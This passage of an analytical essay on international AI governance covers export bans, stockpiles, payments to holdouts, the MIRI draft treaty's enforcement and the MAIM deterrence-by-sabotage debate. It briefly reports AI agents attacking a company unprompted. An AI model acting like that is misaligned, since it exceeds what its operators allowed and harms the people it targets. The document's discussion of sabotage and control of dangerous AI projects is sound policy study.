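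Buyers adapt to export bans partly by going through other countries. After China banned antimony exports to the United States, American imports of antimony compounds from Thailand and Mexico jumped, much as servers reach China through Malaysia. Finding new suppliers takes longer. Japan lost Chinese rare earths for about two months in 2010 and then paid for mines and refining elsewhere, but it took roughly a decade to cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 to 60 percent.

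A region in the middle of an industrial explosion could not wait a decade, but it could prepare. If its use of a material grows in step with its output, a stockpile lasts

t = T × log₂(1 + 0.69 × S/T)

years, where T is the doubling time and S is the size of the stockpile in years of current use. With output doubling every year, a stockpile worth one year of current use lasts nine months, and one worth ten years lasts three. In the earlier example, a region with a quarter of world output overtook everyone else after 20 months. To get that far with no imports at all, it would need a little over three years' worth.

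For the United States, that would be about 60 tons of gallium, which could fit in a few shipping containers. For copper, it would be about 7 million tons, which would cost $72 billion at 2025 prices and equal nearly a third of the world's annual mine output. Purchases on that scale would affect the copper market. China therefore has the most control over the materials that are easiest to stockpile. Copper is much harder to stockpile, but an embargo on it would require Chile, Peru, the Congo and many other sellers to give up their best customer together.

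With a year or two to prepare, the region would probably build stockpiles before an effective embargo began. A coalition that acted before the stockpiles existed could do much more damage, but it would have to impose the embargo on suspicion, before the growth that justified it had begun.

### What a holdout could be offered

A coalition can also pay a holdout to slow down. In the two-country game without a risk of disaster, a country got 4 for racing alone, 3 if both slowed down and 0 for holding back alone. A payment worth between 1 and 3 would therefore leave both countries better off than if the holdout raced alone, as long as the holdout believed that the payments would continue.

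Payments are much less promising if the holdout expects an industrial explosion. In the earlier example, the fast-growing region produced 800 after five years and the rest of the world produced 87. No share of the 87 could buy off a government that believed that forecast. Payments are more promising for most countries, because they doubt they could win a race.

Scher and colleagues would offer new members security as well as AI infrastructure. Access to models would be cheap to provide, since running one more copy costs little, but events in 2026 made that offer less convincing. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter from the American government requiring Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic abruptly shut off Fable 5 for everyone days after its launch. According to Rhodium Group, this angered governments that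 had come to see dependence on American models as a threat to their sovereignty, and made open-weight models more attractive because nobody can withdraw them.

The power to cut off a member's access to shared AI models would help a coalition enforce its rules, but it would also make that access worth less to a country deciding whether to join. Hosting the models in several member countries might help, because no single government could then end access.

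Some governments may want superhuman AI mainly because they fear others will use it against them, and a security guarantee addresses that fear. American protection, and the threat of losing it, helped persuade South Korea to abandon a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s. Weaker promises have a poor record. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. An AI guarantee would also be hard to keep, because the guarantors would have to defend the country against superhuman AI while holding back their own.

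Rewarding holdouts could also encourage other countries to start AI projects just so that someone would pay them to stop. A coalition could reduce this temptation by giving every member the same benefits from the start, though that would cost more.

### Penalties and the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, members first restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries works towards superintelligence anyway, members can turn to diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and then to other ways of disrupting the project.

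Financial sanctions can take effect within days but usually need years to change a government's policy. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves almost as soon as it invaded Ukraine. Russia's economy shrank slightly that year and grew again the next, as its trade moved to China and India. Iran did accept limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, three years after American and European sanctions sharply cut its oil exports. A government that expected superhuman AI within a year might put up with sanctions until then.

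Sanctions look more useful against countries that help a holdout than against the holdout itself. A small trading country that lets chips through to a holdout has a lot to lose from sanctions and little to gain from someone else's AI project. The penalties in America's November chip rule target such countries.

As a last resort, the draft allows "protective actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes on AI facilities. A member would need credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence, and would have to explain the action's purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed. It could not use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a country outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise and would probably treat the attack as an act of war.

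Barnett accepts that leaders might not be willing to use force, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on other countries. This is plausible for a small holdout. To attack a nuclear power, though, leaders would have to fear its AI project more than a nuclear war, and a government could be very worried about superintelligence and still fear nuclear war more.

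Force would also have to come before the holdout had trained a dangerous model, because destroying a data centre afterwards would slow the project's research but might leave the model intact. The files of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, Barnett notes, and nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

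Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state about to gain sole control of superintelligence would endanger all its rivals, whether it used the system against them or lost control of it. The rivals would rather sabotage the project than wait to find out. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, so sabotage would probably work, and a government that foresaw this would have little reason to try. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

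In *Superintelligence Strategy*, rivals would start with espionage, move on to covert sabotage and then open cyberattacks, and attack data centres physically only if everything else had failed. To keep such a contest stable, the paper recommends that states make clear in advance how they would respond, build data centres away from cities, and share enough information to avoid mistakes.

How well this would deter anyone depends on d, the chance that rivals would stop the project in time. If success is worth V and a failed attempt costs C, an attempt pays when

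(1 − d) × V > d × C

A country whose AI project is sabotaged loses only the project, which is far less than it would have lost to nuclear retaliation in the Cold War. If that loss is a tenth of what the country would gain by succeeding, the threat of sabotage deters it only when the chance of being stopped is above 91 percent. To stop the project, rivals would have to notice it in time, decide to act, and succeed. If each step has a 90 percent chance, the chance of all three is just 73 percent, and the country still expects to gain by trying.

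Critics have questioned all three steps. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies who watch chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance. Later events support him, since even METR, with its access to Anthropic, could not determine how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less.

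David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs a threshold that everyone recognises and that leaves enough time to respond. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most concerned about AI that automates its own research, but by the time rivals were sure this was happening, it might be too late to respond. In 2026, companies have been moving towards automated research gradually, with no single step that would obviously justify an attack. No government is publicly known to have responded with sabotage.

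In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that MAIM is comparable to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, on uncertain intelligence, at targets inside another great power. They also expect states to spread out and protect their computing. Even a successful attack might achieve little. If a country's computing doubles every nine months, destroying half of it sets the country back by only about nine months, so its rivals would have to keep attacking and risk a war each time.

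Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a project with so many staff and so much equipment would be hard to keep secret, and that deterrence has worked before without perfectly clear red lines. They argue that rivals could attack again if a project recovered, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to negotiate clearer limits and ways of checking them. They also think the critics have no safer alternative, since a treaty needs some threat behind it too.

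The argument about secrecy is reasonable for a huge new data centre, but much weaker for a change in how a company uses the chips it already has. Repeated attacks would raise d, but would also give both sides more chances to misjudge each other, especially now that AI agents have attacked a company unprompted. MAIM therefore seems more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a way of keeping the peace. The warning could still help start negotiations.

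### Whether chip controls help or hurt an agreement

Export controls that widen a country's lead over a rival also give it more time for safety work. The same controls could make the rival less willing to sign anything. Suppose they lengthen the lead by g months and reduce the chance of an agreement by x, and suppose an agreement would delay dangerous AI by D months. The controls gain more time than they lose when

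g > x × D

If measures against a country that stays outside add six months to the lead, and an agreement would add five years, the measures are worth taking only if they reduce the chance of agreement by less than 10 percentage points.

Nobody knows x. It could even be negative, since China wants the controls lifted and the United States could offer to lift them in return for limits on AI. The two governments traded concessions on export restrictions in 2025. The same US officials could also handle both the export controls and the AI limits in a deal, because the Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, helped write the November chip rule.

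Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reported that the administration issued that rule as Trump prepared to meet Xi. It took effect on the day they met. Five days later, China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, apparently to avoid escalation, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). Relations survived, at least for a while, but this is weak evidence about an AI agreement because China also had tariffs to consider.

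The benefits of chip controls would also come sooner than the drawbacks. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that tighter controls could widen the American lead through 2027. It also quotes Chinese analysts who think the controls could speed up China's move to its own chips. China was trying to make its own chips long before the 2022 controls, so controls are only part of the cause. But if China succeeds, the United States will have less to bargain with, and inspectors will have more chip factories to watch. Controls therefore look better to someone who expects superhuman AI by 2028 than to someone who expects it in the late 2030s.

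The United States could offer to sell China more chips on condition that they stay in declared data centres and regularly confirm their location. This would give up part of the American lead but give inspectors a stock of chips they could count. China would be suspicious of the location checks. In July 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking features in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. China would be more likely to accept the checks if it helped design them and they also applied to American data centres.
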